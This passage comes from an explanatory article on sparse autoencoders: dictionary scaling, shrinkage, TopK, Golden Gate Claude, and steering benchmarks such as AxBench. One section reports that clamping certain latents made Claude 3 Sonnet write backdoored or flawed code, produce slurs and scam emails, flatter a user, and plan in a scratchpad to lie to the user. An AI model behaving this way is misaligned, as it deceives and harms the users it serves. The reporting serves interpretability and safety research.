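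"Towards Monosemanticity" also tested whether a different model would yield the same latents. The team trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, gave it its own dictionary, and paired each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second. The median correlation between paired latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. For the Arabic latent it was 0.91. The paper says this suggests that features exist beyond individual models.

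That conclusion is a little strong. The two transformers had the same design and were trained on the same text, so regularities in the text could account for much of the agreement. "Towards Monosemanticity" calls this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. It also cites some broader support from earlier work. Anthropic had found a base64 neuron in another kind of one-layer model, and Logan Smith's autoencoder for a six-layer model had a German detector much like the paper's.

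### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries contained more latents for the same subject, and these latents were more specific. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their clearest example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents has one for base64. The dictionary with 4,096 has three, which together cover roughly the same text, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

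Of the three base64 latents, one fires more on letters and another more on digits. The digit latent makes the model much less likely to predict another digit next. This is correct because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token never follows another. The third latent seemed to fire at random, but the clue was that it fires strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction few people would have thought to look for in a one-layer model.

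Latents for "the" split even further. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred that respond mainly to this word, each in a different context. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose predicts general words like "denominator" and "remainder". In a larger one, a latent for "the" in machine learning predicts "dataset" and "classifier", while another, for "the" in abstract algebra, predicts "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the pattern isn't a neat tree.

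*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, which the model keeps in tight clusters because features with similar effects on the output have similar directions. A dictionary too small to hold them all covers each cluster with a few broader latents. On this view, the method does not divide the model arbitrarily. A small dictionary summarizes what a large one shows in more detail, so choosing the right size matters less than it seems. Anthropic's announcement, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, described dictionary size as a "knob" for setting the resolution.

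Some evidence supported the theory. The latents do form clusters, and the finer ones differ in what they predict as well as in what activates them. The theory also explained why small dictionaries had latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. These latents were odd because a model has no need to use neurons for such a feature. But if the model has many features for "P" in different contexts, a small dictionary would merge them into one latent.

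*Towards Monosemanticity* also considers that a latent for a combination, such as "the" in a physics paper, may be an artifact of how the dictionary is trained. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" separately. A dictionary that does the same needs two active latents for "the" in a physics paper, but a dictionary with a dedicated latent for the combination needs only one. The L1 penalty rewards sparsity, so it may favour the combination even if the model has no such feature. The paper grants this but argues that the model probably does represent some combinations itself. With separate features, the model could only add the scores for tokens that usually follow "the" to the scores for tokens that usually occur in physics, while a dedicated feature allows a sharper prediction.

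None of this established that an ideal set of features exists. *Towards Monosemanticity* allowed that some features might form continuous families, which would have no correct number of parts and could keep splitting. In January 2024, Anthropic's team wrote in its informal research notes, *Circuits Updates*, that it kept finding interpretable latents but had no clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found them all. Over that year, researchers came to see splitting as more of a problem.

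### Reviving dead latents

The teams differed in what they did about latents that stop activating. Cunningham and colleagues left them alone, though they planned to reinitialise them in future. Bricken and colleagues resampled them four times in the first 100,000 steps of a training run of a million steps:

1. Find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activations, and give each activation a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss. An activation with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
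3. For each dead latent, draw one activation, scale it to length one, and make it the latent's new direction in the dictionary.
4. Point the encoder row the same way but keep it short, at a fifth of the average length for live latents, and set its offset to zero. The latent then fires only weakly at first and disturbs the others less.
5. Reset the optimiser's running averages for the weights that have changed.

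This resampling method worked better than random new weights or no resampling, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss. It also left 168 dead latents in the main dictionary and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million and were mostly impossible to interpret. In the February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, the team concluded that the L1 penalty had produced such nearly dead latents by pushing them towards zero before they learned a useful direction.

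By January, the team had found that more than half the latents in very large dictionaries could die despite resampling, and had replaced it with an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. By the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, it had dropped that term too, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead under a revised training method. The most important revision, in the team's view, was to multiply each latent's value in the L1 penalty by the length of its direction, so that the directions no longer had to have length one.

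### Size, evidence and openness

Robert Huben, a co-author of the September paper, compared the two studies in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). The models differ in size even more than their total parameter counts suggest, because most of a small language model's parameters are used to convert tokens to vectors and back. Huben put Anthropic's model at about 200,000 parameters when those are excluded.

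| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 6 and 24 | 1 |
| Parameters, without token conversion | 19 million and 300 million | about 200,000 |
| Main object of study | residual stream | MLP activations |
| Activations used for training | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Ratings of interpretability | automated | blind human and automated |
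| Test of use by the model | patching on one task, removal of single latents | removal and clamping of single latents |
| Control with shuffled weights | no | yes |

Each study partly makes up for a weakness in the other. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer model, so their results might not hold in deeper ones, but they cited the Pythia results as a reason to think they would. Their human ratings also supported a claim that Cunningham and colleagues had based on automated scores. Neither study had both careful checks and a model of practical use.

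The September paper was easier to reproduce. Cunningham and colleagues used public models and text, and released their code. The paper later passed peer review for ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Anthropic had trained its own transformer for the project, but it put every latent from 90 dictionaries in an online browser, with examples and effects on the output, and added an appendix of training advice. It also invited outside comments, including one from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who had replicated the main results on an open one-layer model and released two trained autoencoders, his code and a tutorial. More than half of his latents were nearly dead, and almost all of these had the same encoder direction.

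Both studies lacked a measure of success. Bricken and colleagues admitted that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They relied on several signs, such as whether latents made sense on inspection and how often they fired, and said they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to indicate a correct setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

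## How were dictionaries scaled to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4?

In May 2024, Anthropic reported a dictionary of 34 million latents trained on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and in June OpenAI reported one of 16 million trained on GPT-4. The studies of the previous autumn had used small models, and Anthropic's had only one layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recalled in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a major concern at the time was that the method might not work on state-of-the-art models and so could never contribute much to AI safety. In its announcement, Anthropic distinguished the engineering problem of the models' size from a scientific risk. Large models behave differently from small ones, so a technique that worked on a one-layer model might have found nothing of interest in Sonnet.

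### What a large dictionary requires

To train a dictionary, researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and collect its activations. Anthropic's study of a one-layer model used 8 billion activations, which come to about 8 terabytes at 512 numbers per activation and two bytes per number. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. The widths of the residual streams in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are unpublished, but at 10,000 numbers per token, 40 billion activations would fill 800 terabytes.

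The activations also need shuffling. Neighbouring tokens come from the same passage, so an autoencoder trained on their activations in order would learn from one subject at a time. Templeton and colleagues had to build a shuffle that worked on the much larger collection of activations.

At the same assumed width, a dictionary of 34 million latents has about 670 billion weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Anthropic's earlier autoencoders had fitted on a single graphics processor, according to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, but the team had to divide the new ones among many. OpenAI split its largest autoencoder 512 ways. It also wrote low-level code that skips the inactive latents once the encoder has determined which few are active. In theory this saves up to five-sixths of the computation.

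Each dictionary covers only one point in the model, so both teams had to choose a layer. Anthropic chose the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where it expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is also narrower than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. Another reason was that a large model may spread a single feature over neurons in several layers, which Anthropic calls cross-layer superposition. The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so it should combine the parts of such a feature, except any that later layers contribute. OpenAI chose a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to contain many features but not so late that the activations serve only to predict the next token.

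### Setting the budget with scaling laws

The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, a team can train a large dictionary for fewer steps or a small one for more. Anthropic used scaling laws to find the best balance. These are formulas fitted to many small training runs and used to predict the results of larger ones. Developers of language models already planned their training this way.

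Anthropic looked for the combination of latents and training steps that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget, first for a four-layer model in April 2024 and then for Sonnet. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about the same proportion. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to choose how long to train the largest dictionary, and extrapolated the learning rate in a similar way.

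This approach uses the training loss to measure quality, but the loss reflects quality only partly. In some cases reported in the April notes, training half as many latents for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but reduced the number of active latents by 30%. According to the notes, the link between loss and usefulness may also break down in large enough dictionaries.

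Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. In the largest, that was fewer than one latent in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

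The dead latents were a setback. In April, the team had reported that in tests on small transformers, its new training method left fewer than 1% of latents dead and could train dictionaries with several million latents without problems. On Sonnet, a third of the latents in a four-million-latent dictionary were dead. The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as that one, but only a little over four times as many live latents.

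### Languages, images and bugs

The live latents were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Korean, Vietnamese and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary for each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge. The team had trained the dictionary on text alone, so the connection must come from Sonnet, which must already give the bridge a similar direction in text and pictures. However, the team picked the images by hand, so these examples don't show how reliably latents respond to images in general.

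Another latent responds to errors in code. It activates when a Python program misspells a variable as "rihgt", and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also activates on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, so it detects more than misspellings. The one-layer model had no comparable latent. Holding such latents at unusual values changed what Sonnet wrote in ways that fitted their descriptions.

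Templeton and colleagues checked how well the descriptions fit four latents, chosen for being easy to describe. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each latent from 0 (irrelevant text) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, and weak ones matched less closely. For example, the bridge latent responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The team also found 100 random latents significantly easier to interpret than 100 random neurons, but they measured this with the same kind of automated score that had been higher for a model with shuffled weights than for a real one.

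It was harder to test the reverse, whether a latent activates on all the text that matches its description. This requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and the description may be broader than what the latent responds to. The Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check.

The team also checked whether the dictionary had merely rediscovered Sonnet's neurons. In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside researcher nonetheless found the correlations remarkably high. But some fairly good matches are likely to occur by chance with so many neurons to choose from.

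### Rare concepts and missing latents

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in its largest dictionary. To look for a concept, the team gave Sonnet a prompt naming the concept, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Sonnet describe each one. A human then judged whether any description was specifically about that concept.

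Templeton and colleagues repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Concepts common in the data nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. The cutoff, where a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent, was a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with 12 million live latents, that is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. Dividing the frequencies by this cutoff put the three dictionaries on nearly the same curve.

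If this pattern holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, ten times as many latents would also require ten times as much data. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it would increase a hundredfold.

The autoencoders were trained on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so a rare concept may lack a latent either because Sonnet represents it weakly or because it seldom appeared in the autoencoder's training text. The reconstruction may still include a concept that has no latent of its own, because other latents can combine to represent it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state".

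### Why the L1 penalty makes latents too weak

Anthropic's dictionaries had another problem, called shrinkage, which comes from the L1 penalty. The earlier example with two neurons shows how it works. The activation (1.2, 1.6) has length 2.0 and lies exactly along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so a latent for that direction should have the value 2.0. If the latent instead has the value c, the reconstruction falls short by 2 − c, and the loss is

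(2 − c)² + λc

Setting the derivative, 2c − 4 + λ, to zero gives

c = 2 − λ/2

With λ at 0.4, the total loss is lowest at a value of 1.8, where the reconstruction error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.72, for a total of 0.76. The correct value of 2.0 has no reconstruction error but a penalty of 0.8. Training therefore produces a value that is too low, even though the dictionary contains exactly the right direction.

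For a feature of any strength g, the same calculation gives g − λ/2, or zero if g is less than λ/2. Each latent that stays above zero loses the same amount, so weaker ones lose a larger share of their value. With λ at 0.4, a latent that should be at 2.0 loses a tenth of its value, one that should be at 0.4 loses half, and one that should be at 0.2 falls to zero.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant loss and used autoencoders trained on the smaller Pythia model to argue that it was a significant problem in practice. To reduce it, they fine-tuned a multiplier for each latent after training. This helps, but no single multiplier can fully undo a constant loss, because raising 1.8 to 2.0 takes a factor of 1.11, while raising 0.2 to 0.4 takes a factor of 2.

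Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders, whatever the size of the dictionary. They tried a different penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large values. This improved their numerical measures but made the latents harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

### TopK

OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a design that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had published in 2013. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

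f(x) = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

If four latents have the values 2.0, 0.3, 1.1 and −0.4, and k is 2, the output is 2.0, 0, 1.1 and 0. Keeping only the k largest values guarantees sparsity, so the loss can be just the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². In the example above, the loss becomes (2 − c)², which is smallest when c is 2.0, the correct value.

TopK also makes experiments simpler because the researcher sets the number of active latents, k, directly. An L1 penalty requires trying several values of λ to get the desired number, and two dictionaries rarely end up with exactly the same number of active latents.

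To test whether TopK prevented shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders, kept the same latents active on each token, and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's own, as the derivation predicts. In TopK autoencoders, the corrections were smaller and had no upward bias. But correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so the TopK autoencoders must also have learned better directions or selected better latents to activate.

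On GPT-2 small, an open OpenAI model from 2019, TopK reconstructed activations better than the standard autoencoder at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. At one dictionary size, it did about as well as the gated autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to address the same shrinkage. The main drawback of TopK is that it uses exactly k latents on every token, whether the token is a comma or the key word in a legal argument. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to fix only the average number of latents per token.

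### Keeping latents alive

A latent that is off contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no training signal and may stay off permanently. Up to 90% of latents died this way when Gao and colleagues took no precautions, but they found that two measures prevented most of these losses.

The first is to start each latent's encoder row pointing the same way as its dictionary direction. The second is an extra loss for dead latents. Training flags any latent that has not activated for about 10 million tokens. It then takes the reconstruction error that the live latents leave behind, e = x − x̂, and has the most strongly responding dead latents, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction ê of that error. The full loss is

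‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

This trains dead latents on whatever the live ones have missed. It adds about 10% to training compute and resembles the extra term that Anthropic tried in January and then dropped.

Only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary were dead, which left about 15 million live ones, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of twice the size. Anthropic's method already included the first measure, so the extra loss is a likely reason for the difference. But the models, layers and training lengths also differed, and nobody has published a comparison of the two methods on the same model at that size.

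### How error falls with size

Gao and colleagues questioned Anthropic's way of fitting scaling laws. In a language model, the prediction is what matters, so the lowest loss for a given budget is a sensible goal. In an autoencoder, the reconstruction is a means to an end, and what researchers want is the latents. A larger dictionary can reach a lower error simply because it has more directions to choose from. So besides finding the best error for each budget, OpenAI trained dictionaries until they stopped improving, and fitted the error L to the number of latents n and the number active k:

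L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here L is the share of the variance that the reconstruction fails to explain. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second doesn't depend on n at all. For GPT-4, the formula gives these values:

| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
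| unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last row surprised the OpenAI team, since an autoencoder with unlimited latents could in principle reconstruct everything. They guessed that part of each activation has too little structure for a dictionary to capture. The row is also an extrapolation, so the trend could change in larger dictionaries.

A separate curve for the best error at each budget, which Gao and colleagues printed in the version they published at ICLR 2025, is

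L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

where C is the computing power spent on the autoencoder as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4. Each tenfold increase in C reduces the second term by about 18%. If the curve held that far, an autoencoder that cost as much to train as GPT-4 itself would still leave about 15% of the variance unexplained.

The activations of larger language models were also harder to reconstruct. In a series of models with the same design as GPT-4, the larger ones needed more latents to reach the same error at the same k, and adding latents reduced their error less.

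### How much of GPT-4 does the reconstruction keep?

OpenAI lacked the budget to train its 16-million-latent dictionary until the dictionary stopped improving, so its results understate what the method can do. To see how much the dictionary missed, Gao and colleagues replaced the real activation in GPT-4 with the reconstruction and measured the model's predictions. The reconstruction scored 98.2% on the usual scale, meaning it worsened predictions 1.8% as much as setting the activation to zero.

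OpenAI's researchers put little weight on this figure, because zeroing the residual stream raises the model's loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction can score well. Instead, they estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model from scratch to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction. Their estimate was about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4, and OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) makes the same comparison.

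Prediction improves slowly as training compute grows, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute is clearly worse but may still be capable. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability. But progress from one generation of models to the next often comes from a roughly tenfold increase in compute, and the dictionary may be losing what separates a strong model from a mediocre one. The measured loss comes from replacing the activations at a single layer, and replacing them at many layers at once would probably increase it.

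### Was bigger better?

OpenAI wanted evidence that larger dictionaries were more useful as well as more accurate. It tested how well the best single latent could predict each of 61 properties that a good dictionary might be expected to represent, such as the language of a text or whether a person is alive. It also removed latents one at a time to measure how many possible next tokens each removal affected, and checked whether simple word patterns could predict when a latent activates.

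The last of these addressed a weakness in automated interpretation. Bills and colleagues had found a neuron that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well because it covers every case where the neuron is active, though it also covers many where the neuron is inactive. Such broad descriptions become more misleading as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific. Word patterns take little enough compute to be checked for both missed activations and false matches, but they cannot express anything abstract.

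Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three tests. Raising k improved the match between latents and known properties and narrowed the effects of removing latents, but it made them harder to describe with word patterns. The best value of k therefore depends on what the dictionary is for.

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, where the majority of latents seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen activations. In GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found latents for the same concept in several languages and for technical ideas such as rings in algebra, but many others activated with no clear pattern. They thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this. They had also trained the dictionaries on passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear.

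### How far from complete?

The two projects addressed the 2023 worry that sparse autoencoders might not scale to large models. They showed that sparse autoencoders can be trained on production models, that their error falls predictably as they grow, and that at least some of their latents are more abstract than anything in a small model. They left open the harder question of how much of a large model a dictionary could ever cover.

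Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet's middle layer, though they had no estimate of the total and were not sure it made sense to think in terms of one. Covering every layer with the existing method would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. OpenAI suggested a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of latents.

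The compute needed to train a larger dictionary depends on how much data each new latent requires. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew as about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so total compute would grow as n^1.65. Going from 16 million latents to a billion would then take about 900 times as much compute. If data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents, as Anthropic's work on rare concepts suggests, it would take about 3,900 times as much. Gao and colleagues expected the n^0.65 trend to fail eventually, because each latent would end up with almost no examples to learn from. Both teams hoped to reduce the compute needed with a mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each input.

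More computing power would not settle whether the latents were the right ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation would have no error and explain nothing, so a falling error alone doesn't show that a dictionary explains the model better. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues could study in detail how to lower their loss, but could not tell whether they had struck the right balance between accuracy and sparsity, or how to find out.

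## What did Golden Gate Claude demonstrate?

Golden Gate Claude was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024, with one latent held far above its normal value. The model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost any question. This showed that the latent's direction influences what the model writes, but not that changing a latent is a precise way to control a model or that finding the direction required an autoencoder.

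### How clamping works

To clamp a latent in Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues followed five steps:

1. Take the activation x at the middle layer and run it through the encoder to get the latent values f(x).
2. Decode those values into the reconstruction x̂, and keep the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Set one latent, number i, to a chosen value c, usually a multiple of the highest value it reached on the training text.
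4. Decode the edited values and add e back.
5. Pass the result to the next layer and let the model continue.

They repeated this at every token, in the user's prompt as well as in the reply. Adding the error back matters because the reconstruction alone would make the model worse at everything. Once e is back, all the other latents cancel out and the edit comes down to

x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

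where d_i is the latent's direction. Suppose the highest value of the bridge latent was 3. Clamping it at ten times its maximum makes c equal to 30. On a question about tax returns, where the latent is off, the edit adds 30 times the bridge direction. On a token where the latent is already at 2, it adds 28 times.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a latent outside its normal range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related latents tend to be active together in ordinary text, while clamping raises only one. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the latent's maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever.

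Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation changed how Sonnet described itself. The model normally answered "what is your physical form?" by saying that it was an AI and had none. With the latent clamped, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". A user reposted a passage containing both answers in the chat thread *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*.

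Clamping the latent for errors in code to a high value made Sonnet invent an error message for a program with no bug. Clamping it to a large negative value made Sonnet predict what a faulty program would have printed without its bug. With one small change to the prompt, Sonnet also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the exact wording.

These results support the latents' descriptions better than more examples of activating text would. The team had based each description on text where the latent was active, then clamped the latent where it was inactive, and the output still matched the description.

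### Twenty-four hours online

The demo opened on 23 May, according to *Timeline of Claude*, two days after the paper came out. Anyone could talk to the altered model by clicking a bridge logo on Claude's website. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

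The software developer Simon Willison called Golden Gate Claude "absurdly fun and weird". In *Golden Gate Claude*, he recorded a request for names for a pet pelican. The model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". In its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, it told the cook to wipe away any fog, pour the chocolate over the bridge, and leave the bridge open to pedestrians.

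Anthropic's announcement of the demo, *Golden Gate Claude*, distinguished the method from asking a model to play a part and from fine-tuning it on new data. It called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and said that being able to make such a change made the company more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. One participant in the chat thread found that statement "terrifying".

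The edit can fairly be called surgical because it changes one latent out of millions, but it affected nearly every reply. The pelican answer still has the form of an answer, but part of its content no longer makes sense.

### Latents for deception, bias and unsafe code

Anthropic's main reason for the research was safety, and Templeton and colleagues searched the dictionaries for latents connected with ways an AI system might do harm. They found latents for flaws and backdoors in code, slurs, flattery, manipulation, secrecy, seizing power, biological weapons and AI systems that improve themselves. They reported what happened when they clamped some of them:

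| Latent | Multiple of its maximum | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| security flaws in code | 5 | wrote C code with a buffer overflow and memory it never freed |
| backdoors | not given | wrote a working backdoor, with a variable named socket_backdoor |
| awareness of gender bias in professions | not given | assumed a nurse was female and discussed the profession's history |
| hatred and slurs | 20 | alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
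| sycophantic praise | 5 | lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented "stop and smell the roses" |
| secrecy | 5 | planned, in a private scratchpad, to lie to the user |
| scam emails | not given | wrote a scam email that its training normally prevents |

The paper gives examples of text that activates other latents, including those for treacherous turns, biding one's time and biological weapons, but describes no results from clamping them.

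In one case, clamping made the model more truthful. When the team told Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. The team noticed that a latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. Clamping this latent at twice its maximum made the model state the word and say that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The effect of the conflict latent would have been hard to predict from its description, because the text that activates it is mostly about people torn between two choices.

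Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these results. A model trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots will represent those things, and representing lies is different from telling them. Clamping the hatred latent forced the model into behavior it had been trained to resist, so the abuse was not a sign of how it normally behaves. Latents for destructive AI and for emotions also became active when someone asked Sonnet about itself, but the model might use them only to say that it is harmless and has no feelings. The team wrote that the work did not show that any of the latents were useful for safety.

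### How precise is it?

Sonnet's dictionary represents the bridge in other latents besides the bridge latent. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents include one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the names of particular bridges and one for landmarks. Clamping the most specific of these produces plenty of text about the bridge, but it doesn't establish that the latent contains all of the model's information about the bridge, or that setting the latent to zero would remove the subject from the model's output.

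Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested the precision of steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output. Clamping is one form of steering. The study measured how steering 29 latents related to social bias and politics affected the model's results on multiple-choice tests. For all 29 latents, steering factors between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

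Even within the range, changing a latent affected topics other than its own. Moving the latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The best result came from a latent for considering multiple perspectives, which reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

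Anthropic concluded that the text that activates a latent does not reliably predict what the latent does, and that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. In a limited comparison, prompting and steering had similar on-target and off-target effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024) found similar practical trade-offs in another model.

### Was the autoencoder needed?

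In the formula for clamping, the autoencoder supplies only the direction d_i and the latent's current value. A good direction found by any other method could be used the same way, and researchers were already steering models with such directions before 2024. One common method, the difference in means, takes the average activation on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't.

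Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had not compared its edits with any baseline, although people already used fine-tuning, steering vectors and other techniques to make specific changes to a model. Casper also thought the edits were chosen too conveniently. A harder test would be to list the desired changes first and then check whether the autoencoder could make them. Casper granted that a fair comparison would be difficult because training a dictionary takes so much computing power before anyone can make an edit.

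The paper does include a baseline comparison in an appendix. For each of seven cases, Templeton and colleagues built a difference-in-means direction from one or two positive and one or two negative examples. This direction worked about as well as the latent in two cases, and only the latent worked in the other five. But all seven were cases where the latent had already succeeded, and a few examples are very little data for the difference-in-means method. Templeton and colleagues said that with more data, other methods might do as well or better.

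One reply to Casper was that steering with directions learned without labels might avoid some failures of training by human feedback. That training rewards answers that people rate highly, so it can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. Raising an honesty latent wouldn't depend on a rater's approval. This is a reasonable hope, but it requires finding a latent that controls honesty and can be raised without harming other behaviour. A direction made from labelled examples would also bypass the raters, so the autoencoder's particular advantage is finding directions nobody thought to look for.

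### AxBench

The first large comparison came in January 2025, when *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested about a dozen ways of making a model write about a given concept. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of open dictionaries. For each layer, *AxBench* sampled 500 concepts from the published descriptions of that layer's latents, so every concept tested had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

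The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 short examples, most of them written by a language model. Half of the examples contained the concept. Each steering method then produced replies to ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. Half of the instructions were used to choose the best strength, and the other half to measure the result.

GPT-4o-mini gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

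score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

A reply with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A model that says nothing but "bridge bridge bridge" therefore gets no credit. These are some of the averages:

| Method | Score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| prompting, with a prompt that a language model wrote for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
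| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction per concept | 0.543 |
| difference in means | 0.239 |
| sparse autoencoder, adding the latent's direction | 0.165 |
| sparse autoencoder, clamping | 0.088 |
| linear probe's direction | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the better autoencoder method, which in turn outscored clamping in Anthropic's style. Difference in means also beat the autoencoder but still did poorly. Learning a direction with ReFT-r1 cost less than one cent per concept.

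The result depends partly on the latents' labels, which came from automated interpretation and often name single words rather than broader ideas. If a label is wrong, the test steers the model toward one concept and scores it on another. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this and tried choosing latents by how well they detected the concept in the labelled examples, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

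AxBench also measures something that suits prompting, since anyone who wants a cooperative model to mention a bridge can ask it to. The benchmark doesn't test steering on a model that resists instructions, or the discovery of concepts nobody had named, where an autoencoder might have more to offer. But it does rule out treating vivid demonstrations like Golden Gate Claude as evidence that latents are a good general tool for controlling output.

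### Choosing better latents

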